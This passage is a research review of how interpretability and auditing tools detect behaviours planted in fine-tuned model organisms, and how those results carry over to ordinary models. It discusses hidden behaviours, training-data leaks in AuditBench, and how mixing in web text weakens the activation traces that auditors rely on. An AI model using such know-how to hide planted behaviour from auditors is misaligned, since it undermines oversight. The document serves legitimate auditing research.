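Narrow fine-tuning can make a planted behaviour unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* studied 33 model organisms built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data ranged from false facts about baking to risky financial advice. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 pieces of web text and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then converted these averages into words with Patchscopes and the logit lens, and used them to steer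 the organism.

Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscopes tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and model, even though the web text was unrelated to it. An investigator who had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 30 of the 33 organisms (91%). An investigator without the results succeeded on 39%, even with up to 50 questions. Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, so an auditor could not rely on it there.

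The researchers suspected overfitting, since all the training examples shared a topic. To test this, they took three organisms trained on false facts for each of three language models, and replaced the part of their activations along the difference with the original model's values. On average, the organisms built on each language model then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and those built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 predicted ordinary web text better.

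Mixing in a tenth as much unrelated web text as fine-tuning data weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts, no investigator reliably identified more than the broad topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B.

A strong trace can make several methods succeed together. In these experiments, Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering all used the same activation differences. On a testbed where only some models have a trace, the methods' errors would correlate because of how the models were made. Removing the traces from every model could lower the correlation while increasing joint failures, as in the last rows of the earlier table.

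Fine-tuning does not always leave such a trace. Wang and colleagues trained their clinical models to choose biased answers to medical questions, and Patchscopes found almost no relevant tokens, even in models trained without mixed-in data.

Model organisms can also behave oddly outside their planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tests AuditBench's Qwen models and two other collections of model organisms. Most had less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and many followed instructions less well, even when their general knowledge had hardly changed. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model.

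Some models also repeated their training data. Of 18,584 completions from AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4, the fictional AI system in those documents, or its fictional developer. In a sample of these leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as fact, which amounts to roughly 3% of all completions. If the leaks were spread evenly, an auditor who read 100 completions would have about a 95% chance of seeing the hidden behaviour described. Leaks this common would make even simple black-box methods look effective.

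Commenters on the note dispute how serious the damage is. One of AuditBench's developers says that the team trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning, and that the benchmark's main results come from Llama. Another commenter argues that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow instructions less exactly, but accepts that the planted behaviours are too conspicuous for a good auditing test. A third describes a tool that looks for text to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. It detected AuditBench's behaviours 73% of the time on average, more than any tool tested before it.

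Planting a mechanism can hide evidence as well as expose it. Wang and colleagues found that the 80 Pando models they examined kept 86% of the original model's conversation score, but their reasoning was much less natural. One model, trained to answer only yes or no, gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, while a retrained version with the same rule did explain. A black-box method might fail on such models only because the training damaged their ability to talk about their answers.

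### Testing tools on behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on unexpected behaviours in ordinary models. They sampled 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for something surprising. The investigator then edited the prompt to find the cause and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

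Gemma 3 27B read a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

Each experiment tests one claim, that a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour. The researchers counted the claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. A second AI model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words.

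The table gives the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, over 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

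None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Changing the number of tool calls made no difference, and tests on a second model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result.

The tools did change Claude's individual predictions, and all three tended to shift them towards "no effect". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

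Karvonen and colleagues did not publish joint failure rates, but their figures imply a minimum. On edits that changed the behaviour, Claude was wrong on 27% of claims without a tool. The oracle corrected Claude's error on about 3.6% of all claims, the NLA on 2.9% and the SAE on 3.1%. Even if each tool corrected different claims, Claude would still be wrong with all three on at least 17%. If the errors were independent, that figure would be only about 4%. The phi correlation between errors is at least 0.37 for each pair of tools. These are joint failures in a naturally trained model, though they include Claude's own errors in reading the conversation, which no tool corrected.

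The tools may have failed because they revealed topics but not causes. The NLA usually described both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The judge found weaker clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding these clues to a prediction based on the conversation hardly improved the prediction.

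Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with auditing games, where a fine-tuned behaviour often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt, so an investigator can't find it by looking for something out of place. The tasks also differ in that an auditor has to discover a hidden behaviour, while the predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge what causes it. Pando uses a task similar to the predictor's, but with planted rules, and SAEs gave little help there either. The type of task may therefore matter as much as whether the behaviour was planted.

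The study also excluded steering and patching, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor is supposed to predict, so the result applies only to tools that read activations.

### Which results should carry over

One view is that failures on planted models carry over to ordinary models but successes don't. Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis" on these grounds. Karvonen and colleagues argue similarly that a method's failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for its performance on questions that nobody can check. By the same reasoning, if two methods both miss a strong and isolated planted behaviour, researchers shouldn't expect one to catch what the other misses when the behaviour is subtler.

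Some evidence supports this asymmetry. SAEs helped little with either Pando's planted rules or ordinary behaviour. Oracles and SAEs helped on some AuditBench models, but that success did not recur in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment. Szablewski and colleagues found that behaviours from integrated training or distillation were often harder to detect than those from standard fine-tuning.

The opposing view is that neither failures nor successes carry over without a check, because planting can create joint failures as well as hide them. The argument from easy cases holds only if planted models are easier for every method, and some may not be. For example, EAP and subnetwork probing both use gradients, so the very small gradients in InterpBench's models could make them fail together even where the circuit is simple. The logit lens recovered more of Pando's rules from retrained models that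 had regained general ability, so its failures on the damaged originals may make it look weaker than it is.

Researchers have better grounds to expect a joint failure in ordinary networks when they know its cause and can look for it there. If two methods failed because of tiny gradients, researchers can measure the gradients of the network they want to study. If both failed because they removed one component and another compensated for it, the problem probably does carry over, since GPT-2 small has backup heads that compensate in this way in the IOI task. Researchers have no similar way to check whether a phi of 0.9 from sixteen small transformers holds for a large language model.

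### Partial answer keys for ordinary models

Several kinds of evidence can partly replace an answer key. The model's mistakes are convenient because researchers can collect them without training anything new. But Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing these mistakes necessary, not sufficient, for explaining the model. They raised the share of GPT-2's mistakes that the hand-found IOI circuit matched from 14% to 20% just by adding a constant preference for the wrong name, which explains nothing about how GPT-2 makes those mistakes.

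Prompt edits cover a wider range of behaviour and cost about two dollars per investigation. They work best when a behaviour has one clear cause in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague causes or several simultaneous changes, so their results may not apply to messier behaviour.

Researchers can also plant a cue in the prompt without changing the model's weights. For example, they might add a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, then remove it and see whether the answer changes. This gives them a known cause in an ordinary network. However, such cues are a narrow test. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted cues but by only 2 on more general questions.

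The contradiction check that Gorbett and colleagues used gives a minimum rate of joint failure for methods that return verdicts on claims, even when the correct verdicts are unknown.

All of these substitutes test whether an explanation predicts what a model does, so two methods could both pass and still give the same wrong account of the model's mechanism. But the substitutes offer many more cases than most planted testbeds. With 1,294 independent claims, a correlation of 0.5 between two tools' errors would have a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.54. The real interval would be wider because up to four claims come from the same investigation.
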